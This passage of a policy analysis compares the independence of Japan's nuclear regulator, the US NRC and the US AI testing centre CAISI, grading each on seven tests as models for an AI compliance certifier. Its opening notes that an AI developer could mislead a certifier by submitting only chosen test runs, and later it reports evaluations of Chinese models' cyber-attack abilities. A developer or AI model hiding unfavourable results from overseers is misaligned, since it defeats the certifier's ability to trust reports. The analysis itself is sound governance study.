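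The NRA learned of the manipulation from a whistleblower, after roughly a decade of review. Its staff could have checked every calculation on the 20 waves and found nothing wrong, because Chubu had deceived the agency by leaving out other waves. An AI developer could mislead a certifier in the same way by choosing which test runs to submit. The certifier would need to see the complete logs or run the tests itself.

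### Foreign reviews

An IRRS mission in January 2016 concluded that the NRA had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed more technical competence, according to the IAEA. The reviewers made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions. They also repeated the 2007 mission's concern that inspectors could not go wherever they wanted. By the follow-up mission in January 2020, almost 13 years after the 2007 mission, Japan had established an inspection programme with greater powers of access, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

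Another mission, made up of 18 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff, arrived in January 2026, three weeks after Chubu admitted that its earthquake data might be unsound. According to the NRA's summary, the reviewers found that it made its decisions transparently. The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) told the IAEA's board that the reviewers had observed "a highly independent regulator". Both accounts come from the NRA or the Japanese government, and reviewers had also praised NISA. But this time the praise is consistent with a public record of decisions against operators.

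### Parliament's missing oversight

The parliamentary inquiry's first recommendation called for a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor the new regulator. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the inquiry, later complained that this monitoring was not happening and that a weak parliament was failing to keep the bureaucracy in check. The lower house has had a special committee on nuclear issues since 2013, so his complaint is probably that its members do too little.

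The government reports to parliament every year on its response to parliament's inquiry, but the Cabinet Office's report for fiscal 2025 covers only recommendations two to six. The inquiry addressed the first recommendation to parliament itself, and no one else is required to report on it. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a private review, noted that neither the government's inquiry nor parliament's appeared to plan a re-examination after ten years. It argued that parliament should have provided for one from the start.

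Parliament still has to approve each commissioner and receives an annual report from the NRA. A committee that questioned the commissioners regularly might have asked about the talks with METI before somebody leaked the documents. Such a committee could also add to the pressure for quick restarts, since the governing party would usually have the most seats.

### The NRA on the seven tests

| Test | On paper | In practice | Main reason |
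|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Pass | Pass | The NRA can inspect freely and order improvements, and it barred TEPCO from operating a plant |
| Separation | Pass | Partial | No promoter directs the NRA, but its staff discussed reactor lifetimes privately with METI |
| Outside pressure | Pass | Partial | Commissioners have fixed terms and refused Tsuruga 2, but let an outside deadline rush the lifetime rules |
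| Resources | Partial | Partial | The law guarantees no source of funding, and the NRA needs younger technical staff |
| Staff interest | Partial | Partial | The no-return rule covers ministries but not companies that lend staff |
| Reporting | Pass | Partial | The NRA gave a minister bad news about Monju, but has no comparable case abroad |
| State operator | Pass | Pass | The NRA is outside the ministries that run or own reactors and has restrained both Monju and TEPCO |

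The resources grade reflects a continuing shortage of expertise. In September 2026 the NRA adopted a personnel strategy because its technical staff were ageing, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (2026).

The NRA's better grades for formal independence came from legislation. The 2012 law took licensing away from METI's minister, protected the commissioners from dismissal and stopped staff from moving back to METI, and a later amendment to the reactor law widened inspectors' access. The decisions on Monju, Sendai and Tsuruga depended on the commissioners' conduct, because a timid commission with the same powers could have granted more time in each case.

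The NRA's commissioners have been firmest on technical questions about a single plant or operator. They were more accommodating when the prime minister wanted to change national policy on reactor lifetimes. An AI compliance certifier's hardest decisions would be more like the one on reactor lifetimes, because refusing a certificate would embarrass the whole government.

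## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission before and after the 2026 Supreme Court ruling

Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had fixed terms and protection from dismissal for 37 years before Japan's commissioners gained anything similar. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids such protection at a comparable agency. The ruling almost certainly ended the NRC's protection too, although Congress had not changed the law. The NRC is now an example of how much independence a regulator can keep when the president can dismiss its members at will.

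### How Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the first American nuclear regulator, both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing rules so strict that they would hold back the industry's growth. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics complained that the AEC's standards for radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too lax.

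The AEC first tried to separate the two jobs internally. In 1961 it divided them between a general manager and a director of regulation, and in 1963 it moved the two staffs to different locations. Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety might well have allowed this arrangement. But the same commissioners still headed both sides, and the criticism continued. By 1973 supporters of nuclear power wanted a legal separation as much as its critics did, and that year the AEC itself asked for one.

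President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. In January 1975, the NRC took over nuclear regulation and a separate agency took over development. That agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

### What protected the commissioners

The 1974 law put five commissioners in charge of the NRC. The president appoints them for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law allows the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*. However, the president can make another commissioner chair at any time, and the former chair keeps a seat and a vote.

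Fixed terms alone give officials little protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* explains that officials have had considerable independence when the law combined a fixed term with limits on removal. The NRC also wrote its own safety rules, and before 2025 it could issue them without White House approval.

In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, argues that the commission was never wholly independent. He points out that presidents chose commissioners to make regulation stricter or looser, or to stop a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The White House budget office had to approve the NRC's budget, and Congress once forced the commission to revoke a policy on very small risks. The IAEA's standards allow most of this political influence, as long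 as it doesn't dictate a particular safety decision.

Stein puts more weight on the checks inside the agency. The NRC's staff evaluate an application, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviews it in public meetings. Only the commissioners can then issue the licence. A commissioner who wanted to ignore a safety problem would have had to overrule both groups of specialists, including the committee that had reviewed the application in public.

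### Two presidential orders in 2025

On 18 February 2025, President Donald Trump ordered independent agencies to send every significant rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before publishing it. The order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), also lets the White House budget director stop an agency from spending money on particular activities, where the law allows. Agency staff may not adopt a legal interpretation that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. The White House could therefore influence how the NRC interprets "adequate protection" of the public, unless a court disagreed.

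The order covers rules, which do not include licences for individual reactors. Even so, the review has reached some fairly small matters, such as the approval of casks for storing spent fuel and the NRC's annual schedule of fees. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC now publishes a draft rule only after the White House office has agreed to it. If the NRC and the office cannot agree, the president decides.

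Trump issued a second order on 23 May, blaming the NRC for the shortage of new reactors and setting a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. He directed the commission to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and decide on any new reactor within 18 months of an application. He also told it to cut staff in some areas, reorganise to process licences faster and reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk.

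The Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) states that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". Trump presented this provision, the most important one for the NRC's independence, as the wish of Congress, but a 2024 law had only required the NRC to be efficient and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. A regulator can obey that law by dropping pointless requirements, whereas a duty to facilitate nuclear power gives it a stake in how many reactors get built, much as the AEC had.

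### Hanson's dismissal and the Energy Department's influence

On 13 June 2025 the White House fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, by email. His term ran until 2029, and he was the first NRC commissioner any president had fired, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

Hanson had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. The White House gave no specific reason for firing him, and a spokesperson said only that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Disagreement with the president is not among the three grounds for removal in the 1974 law, and Hanson called the dismissal illegal. Several pro-nuclear groups were worried too. Utility Dive quotes the American Nuclear Society's warning that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and could delay the nuclear expansion Trump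 wanted.

The Department of Energy meanwhile gained influence inside the commission. Three serving officials told Camacho that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House, and sometimes at their direction. A steering committee that recommends changes to the agency includes Seth Cohen, the department's senior legal adviser, and the NRC's new general counsel, who came directly from the department.

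According to three people who knew about a White House meeting in the summer of 2025, the president's personnel director made it clear to Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, that the energy secretary was in charge. Caputo, who had long favoured lighter regulation, was reportedly furious. She announced her resignation a few weeks later, citing family reasons.

Most of this evidence comes from anonymous officials speaking to one news organisation, and two Energy Department officials denied that the secretary's representative at the NRC had told commissioners how to vote on specific items. But David Wright, then the NRC's chair, described one episode publicly. In September 2025 he told a Senate committee that Cohen had expected the commission more or less to "rubber-stamp" designs that the Energy and Defense departments had approved, and that he had refused. Another person familiar with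 the meeting told Camacho that Cohen had only proposed simultaneous safety reviews.

### New rules in 2026

In 2026 the NRC began to reorganise itself and replace its rules. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). In October it finished a rule on reactor designs already tested by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Defense Department.

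Trump's May order had told the NRC to examine only the new risks such designs would pose in commercial use. The final rule is more cautious. Companies may submit the departments' test data, but they must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards and show that they meet the NRC's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a copy of the commission's announcement. A reactor that was safe enough at a remote federal laboratory might need more protection near a town. The review's independence depends on whether NRC engineers are willing to question the departments' data.

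The commission was less cautious about its outside experts. In November it announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, a phrase from Trump's order. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supported the change. It may save the experts from repetitive work, but the public will probably be able to read an outside opinion on fewer of the agency's decisions.

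### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The case that changed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's legal position concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The lower courts ruled for her because *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision, had upheld limits on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners.

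On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. No president can carry out the laws alone, so other officials must use part of that power on the president's behalf. Roberts argued that a president can answer to voters for those officials only if he can dismiss them. The Constitution does not mention dismissal, so Roberts relied heavily on a 1789 debate in the first Congress, which he read as settling the question in the president's favour.

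In 1935, the U.S. Supreme Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the agency exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges them in its own proceedings, and sues them in court. The court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, thought the historical record much less clear. Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She predicted chaos for the courts and agencies that had to apply the ruling, and criticised the majority for exempting the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In a separate decision that day, the court upheld protection for the bank's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition".

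### What the ruling settles for the NRC

The court ruled only on the FTC. But the 1974 law protects NRC commissioners in the same words, and the NRC, like the FTC, writes binding rules and decides cases in its own hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that such provisions now appear to be "on precarious legal footing". Scott Segal, an energy lawyer at Bracewell, says the NRC does exactly the kind of work the majority assigned to the president (Bracewell, 2026). The Federal Reserve's exemption is unlikely to cover an agency founded as recently as 1975. A commissioner who sued over a dismissal today would almost certainly lose.

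The rest of the 1974 law probably survives, because in earlier cases of this kind the court struck out the limit on removal and left the agency's other powers intact. The Senate must still confirm commissioners, only the commission can license a reactor, and courts can still overturn a licence that breaks the law. The ruling concerned dismissal, so it did not give the president a vote on any licence.

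The limit on party membership is now much weaker. A president could dismiss the two commissioners from outside the governing party and leave their seats empty. The other three would still form a quorum and could issue licences.

The court left open whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency head. At the NRC, this could eventually affect the engineers who write safety evaluations. The majority also suggested that Congress may protect a body with no executive power. That might include one that only investigates and advises, which matters for any plan for an independent AI body.

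Congress could restore part of the protection indirectly by requiring a larger quorum or a supermajority, options the Congressional Research Service mentions. If the NRC needed four votes to act, three commissioners from the president's party could not issue a licence alone. But one or two absent or obstinate members could then stop the commission from acting.

### Safety, delay and elected control

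Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, says that politicians and the industry are now influencing the regulator, with consequences for public safety. In *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Penn State law professor Jud Mathews argues that accidents are now more likely unless others compensate. The commission must review many unfamiliar designs just as it loses its means of resisting a president who wants them approved quickly. Companies have also long relied on the NRC to find their mistakes, and some may lack the skill to find their own.

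Mathews accepts that an accident is not inevitable. Insurers could charge careless operators more, Congress could hold hearings, and judges could enforce the NRC's duty to provide adequate protection. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a president would find it harder to stretch the meaning of that duty. But judges are poor at checking engineering, and they usually act after the agency has granted a licence.

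The mechanism Mathews describes is plausible, but it cannot yet be tested against experience. Severe reactor accidents are so rare that several years without one would prove very little. Decisions on individual reactors would be better evidence, such as the commissioners approving a design despite their staff's unresolved objections.

The government's first argument is that regulators make choices that affect the whole country, but voters cannot remove them. When a president is in charge, voters know whom to blame. Roberts argued that agencies free of the president are not free of politics, because they become more dependent on Congress. The second argument is that an overcautious regulator can do harm. As Trump's May order pointed out, when reactors aren't built, people burn other fuels that pollute.

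Voters can hold a president accountable more easily when the harm from a decision comes soon enough for them to act on it. A reactor licensed in 2027 may run for 60 years, and a weakness in its design could cause an accident long after the president who wanted it approved has left office. Accountability also depends on voters knowing who decided what. Under the White House review, the public does not see a draft rule until the White House and the NRC have agreed on it. Stephen Burns, another former NRC chair, told Camacho that the process had become less transparent. If the government wanted voters to judge its control of the NRC, it could publish the changes it asks for.

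The government's second argument is about delay. According to the May order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Of those the NRC has authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, blames cheap natural gas and a lack of finance, and sees Trump's reforms as a test of whether regulation was the problem. They are a poor test, because Congress has also approved $3 billion for demonstration reactors and technology companies want more electricity for AI. A surge in construction would therefore not show that the NRC had been the obstacle.

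Stein has better evidence of delay inside the commission. Its procedures call for votes within 18 to 60 days, but since 2019 commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules, and only 20% of the votes were on time. That is a serious failure, but correcting it did not require ending the commissioners' protection from removal. The law already allowed a president to remove a commissioner for neglect of duty, and as Stein notes, no president tried to remove one over late votes.

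The law also left President Obama free to act in 2011, when four commissioners complained that the chair, Gregory Jaczko, was intimidating staff. Obama could have demoted him without giving a reason. The White House instead pressed him quietly to resign, and the problem continued for another seven months.

Presidential control has caused delays too. In May 2025 the commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy. The draft went to the White House in July and was still there the following February. Stein also found that a full commission works nearly twice as fast as one with three members, so dismissing commissioners may slow the licensing that the president wants to speed up.

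### Article 8(2) under presidential control

Article 8(2) requires the regulator to be separate from promoters and users of nuclear energy, but not from the president, so the Supreme Court's ruling does not by itself put the United States in breach. When the State Department advised in 1995 that the country needed no new law to comply, it did not rely on the commissioners' protection from dismissal.

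Trump's White House has set a target of 400 gigawatts of nuclear power, but that probably does not make it a promoting body. Many governments have a policy of expanding nuclear power, and nearly all of them appoint the head of their regulator. If such a policy made the head of government a promoting body, few countries with nuclear programmes could comply, and the drafters are unlikely to have intended that.

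The Energy Department's influence is a more serious problem. The department promotes nuclear energy, runs reactors, and sponsors designs that the NRC will have to review. If the officials who spoke to Camacho are right that the commission needs the department's consent for major decisions, the separation is no longer effective, despite the 1974 law. If the department only gives advice that commissioners are free to reject, the United States still complies with the Convention. Other parties can ask about this in writing before the next review meeting.

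The United States now falls short of the IAEA's stricter standards on both political pressure and conflicting duties. The president can fire NRC commissioners for disagreeing with him, and the May order gave them a duty to facilitate nuclear power.

### The NRC on the seven tests

In each pair of grades, the first is for the rules on paper and the second for practice.

| Test | Before 2025 | December 2026 | Main reason |
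|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Pass / Pass | Pass / Pass | The NRC can still refuse licences, inspect plants and order changes |
| Separation | Pass / Pass | Partial / Partial | A presidential order added a duty to facilitate nuclear power, and Energy Department officials help to steer reforms |
| Outside pressure | Pass / Partial | Partial / Partial | Commissioners have lost their protection from dismissal, and the White House can change draft rules |
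| Resources | Pass / Pass | Partial / Partial | The White House can redirect spending, and the NRC lost more than 10% of its staff in a year |
| Staff interest | Pass / No separate grade | Pass / No separate grade | Commissioners may hold no other job, and federal ethics law covers staff |
| Reporting | Pass / Partial | Partial / Partial | The chair can address Congress directly, but the White House now clears the agency's strategic plans |
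| State operator | Partial / No separate grade | Partial / No separate grade | The NRC regulates a federally owned power company but not most of the Energy Department's reactors |

The grade for outside pressure before 2025 is partial because of the Jaczko affair. A report by Republicans in Congress suggested that members might see some commission votes as unsupportive of the Obama administration. Republicans had an interest in saying so, but four commissioners, including Democrats, had complained about Jaczko's conduct.

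The NRC still gets a partial grade for its formal protections against outside pressure, because outsiders still cannot issue or refuse a licence and the commission must defend its decisions in court. It avoids a failing grade for how it resists pressure in practice, because no public evidence shows that it has softened a safety finding about a particular reactor. That could change quickly, since the designs the Energy Department has tested have not yet gone through the new process.

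The grade for separation in practice is the least certain. Written proof that the Energy Department had decided the outcome of a safety review would change it to a fail. Wright's refusal to rubber-stamp designs counts in the commission's favour, but by January 2026 Trump had replaced him as chair with Ho Nieh. Wright remains a commissioner, but the president can now dismiss him from that post.

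## The US testing centre in the Commerce Department

The American centre that tests AI models has never had the kind of protection the NRC lost in June 2026. No law established it, its director has no fixed term, and it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Its official duties include defending American AI companies against foreign regulation. In 2026 it lost two directors, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings.

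### A centre that no law created

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, on President Biden's instructions. Biden's executive order on AI also required companies that trained the largest models to share some safety results with the government, as Goldman (2026) recalls in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, but kept the institute.

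In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the testing centre into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's latest name, abbreviated CAISSI, includes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. A minister could thus change the centre's name and purpose by announcement, whereas Japan needed an act of parliament to replace NISA.

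The centre is part of NIST, whose director answers to the commerce secretary. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. They did not provide for public reporting of the tests, and other leading developers had no such agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The May 2026 agreements added three companies and allow testing in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

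The terms of the centre's partnerships depend on the politicians in charge. According to the department's announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the developers nor the rest of the government has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings.

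### Testing models and defending their makers

NIST lists six groups of duties for the centre. Five concern guidelines, testing, the study of foreign models and coordination with other agencies. Under the sixth, which is promotional, the centre must represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and work with NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

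These duties would conflict if the centre became a compliance certifier. If the parties to an AI ban were negotiating what counts as serious weapons uplift, the centre's duty to resist burdensome rules would give it reason to argue for a high threshold, because a low one would catch more American models. It would then test American models against the threshold it had helped to raise, and other governments would have good reason to doubt the results.

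Combining the two jobs has some justification, since people who understand the tests are useful in talks about standards, and a country may legitimately oppose a badly designed foreign rule. Article 8(2) might allow one organisation to do both if the functions were separate, but NIST describes no such division within the centre. Paragraph 2.9 of the IAEA's GSR Part 1 would rule out the promotional duty even if the functions were separate.

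The Commerce Department, which oversees the centre, promotes AI more openly than the centre does. When it approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, it said the exports would promote American dominance in AI. Lutnick's position resembles that of METI's minister in NISA's time, although Japanese law at least required that minister to put safety first.

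### Two directors and a deleted page

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Four days later it replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns but said the department had decided on a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

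The department confirmed the change, but the reported reason comes from unnamed officials. The Washington Post reported that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. According to Goldman, other unnamed officials complained that nobody had told them about the appointment. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction.

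A recent employee of a major developer may well have a conflict of interest, but the usual remedy is to sell any shares and stand aside from cases involving the former employer. If officials objected to Anthropic as a political opponent, they were applying a loyalty test. Such a test is a danger to a testing body even when nobody asks it to go easy on a company, because a director who saw a predecessor lose the job over ties to one developer has a reason to be hard on that developer's models.

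A smaller incident followed. On 5 May the department announced the three new agreements with developers, but by 11 May the announcement had disappeared from its website, as Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The link first produced an error message and later led to the centre's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion. It may have meant little, since testing continued, but governments relying on a certificate would need to know the terms on which the certifier had seen the models.

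### Executive Order 14409 and the reported halt to publication

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies the leading role in testing models for hacking ability. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a classified way to measure this ability and a voluntary arrangement with developers. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, rules out reading this part as authority for a mandatory licence.

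The order does not mention the centre. It only requires the three lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. A draft from May did not include the secretary in the consultations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. That draft also allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14 days.

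In August a White House official said the agencies had completed the voluntary framework on time, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The framework covers only cyber abilities, so a developer could take part fully without anyone testing whether its model helps with biological or chemical weapons. The centre's own voluntary evaluations do cover those weapons.

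A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The newspaper's unnamed sources linked the instruction to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The newspaper identified Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Asked for comment, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

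Some publication continued. On 17 July NIST released a summary of the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable as an American model released six months earlier, and its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.

Six days later the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They gave the model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber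 Capabilities* (2026).

These are substantial technical reports, but both are about the products of foreign rivals, and American models appear mainly for comparison. If officials allowed the centre to publish the weaknesses of Chinese models while holding back its reports on American ones, they were using honest test results for promotion. A compliance certifier would need to publish its findings on American models, because those are the findings foreign governments would care about most.

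The centre's influence was also tested on 12 June, when the Commerce Department's export control bureau ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau apparently acted because another company had warned it about a loophole in the models' restrictions, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

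The centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Wiles did not usually deal with AI policy but had listened to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

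### Fall's resignation and questions from Congress

The department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months. An official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none on 8 November.

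By then members of both parties had complained. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote on 26 June asking that the centre be able to continue its work and publish its research where possible. He argued that public findings helped outside researchers and helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and only copied it to Lutnick, evidently because he thought the White House controlled the centre's publications (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

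Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask for the specific reasons behind the changes of director, the deleted agreement details and the blocked reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna cited press reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall, although in Fall's case the department had confirmed only a resignation. He also complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study these and publish "as appropriate".

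Both letters rely heavily on competition with China. In Washington, this is an effective argument for preserving the centre and letting it publish on Chinese models. It is a weaker argument for publishing an American model's failures, because publishing them might help a Chinese competitor.

### White House control of the centre

In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. On 12 October the news website The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

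An unnamed White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If so, the White House had been helping to run the centre, with Lutnick's agreement, since about the time Burns was removed.

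In November two unnamed former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account, saying the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Its statement mentioned the new force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. The two accounts support each other, but The Information described a planned transfer of three people, while the Associated Press described an informal line of reporting.

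Direct contact with the White House could be a strength. Paragraph 2.8(e) of GSR Part 1 requires regulators to have access to the highest levels of government. In June, the centre apparently had too little influence over a decision about a model it had just tested. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and money.

But paragraph 2.8(e) is meant to let a regulator deliver its own advice. Kratsios and Cairncross would manage the people who give that advice, and Cairncross had reportedly helped stop the centre's public reports. Kratsios also opposes global governance of AI, so he would not welcome a finding that gave foreign governments a say over an American model. On this evidence, the arrangement is closer to the pressure that paragraph 2.8(d) forbids, although no one has shown that the White House changed a test result.

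Written rules could give the centre the right to send its findings to the president and Congress unaltered, and could require officials to put any instructions to the centre in writing. An informal arrangement has neither safeguard. It also gives the White House influence over the people who would have to refuse a certificate, even though a refusal would embarrass the White House most.

### A budget of $10 million or $15 million

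The Associated Press gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, and Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026. The figures are compatible because Congress approved up to $10 million for the centre in January 2026, and a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, adds $5 million in 2026. The Associated Press calculates that Britain's institute has eight times as much money as the centre, while Transformer, using the higher American figure, puts it at almost six times.

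A third of the centre's money for 2026 is temporary. According to Goldman, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also considers the centre underfunded, so the complaint does not come only from Trump's opponents.

The centre has very good staff for its size. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But Transformer observed that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. The comparison may be unfair, because developers choose what to include in these documents and the centre does some of its work in classified settings. Even so, it suggests that a certifier responsible for every American developer would need many more people.

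### The centre on the seven tests

| Test | On paper | In practice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Fail | Partial | No statute gives the centre any powers, but developers have let it carry out more than 40 evaluations |
| Separation | Fail | Partial | The minister who promotes AI directs the centre, but no public evidence shows that a promoter settled a test result |
| Outside pressure | Fail | Partial | Nothing protects the director or the right to publish, but nobody has shown that staff softened a finding |
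| Resources | Partial | Partial | Congress approves the money a year at a time, and staff can run their own tests but are few |
| Staff interest | Partial | No separate grade | Federal ethics law covers employees but not every outside collaborator |
| Reporting | Fail | Partial | The department controls its channels, but the centre works directly with its British counterpart |
| State operator | Partial | No separate grade | The centre is outside the agencies that use AI for defence and intelligence but has no power over them |

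The centre would fail on separation even without its promotional duties, because Lutnick could still direct its decisions. Removing those duties would make its staff more credible abroad, but to pass, the centre would also have to leave the department or have its findings legally protected from interference by the secretary.

The centre does better on four tests in practice than on paper. Its access to models depends on the developers' goodwill, so its partial grade for legal authority could become a fail the first time a company refused. The grade for outside pressure is also generous, because a halt to publication hides the evidence that would show whether anyone had softened a report. That grade would become a fail if a leaked draft differed from the final version without a technical reason.

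The staff-interest grade is lower than the NRC's because the centre relies more on outsiders. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to join as guest researchers, through partnerships with non-profit groups, or through federal hiring. The guest and partnership arrangements bring in scarce skills, but they need their own rules on owning shares and doing outside work. Staff also move to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving in early 2025.

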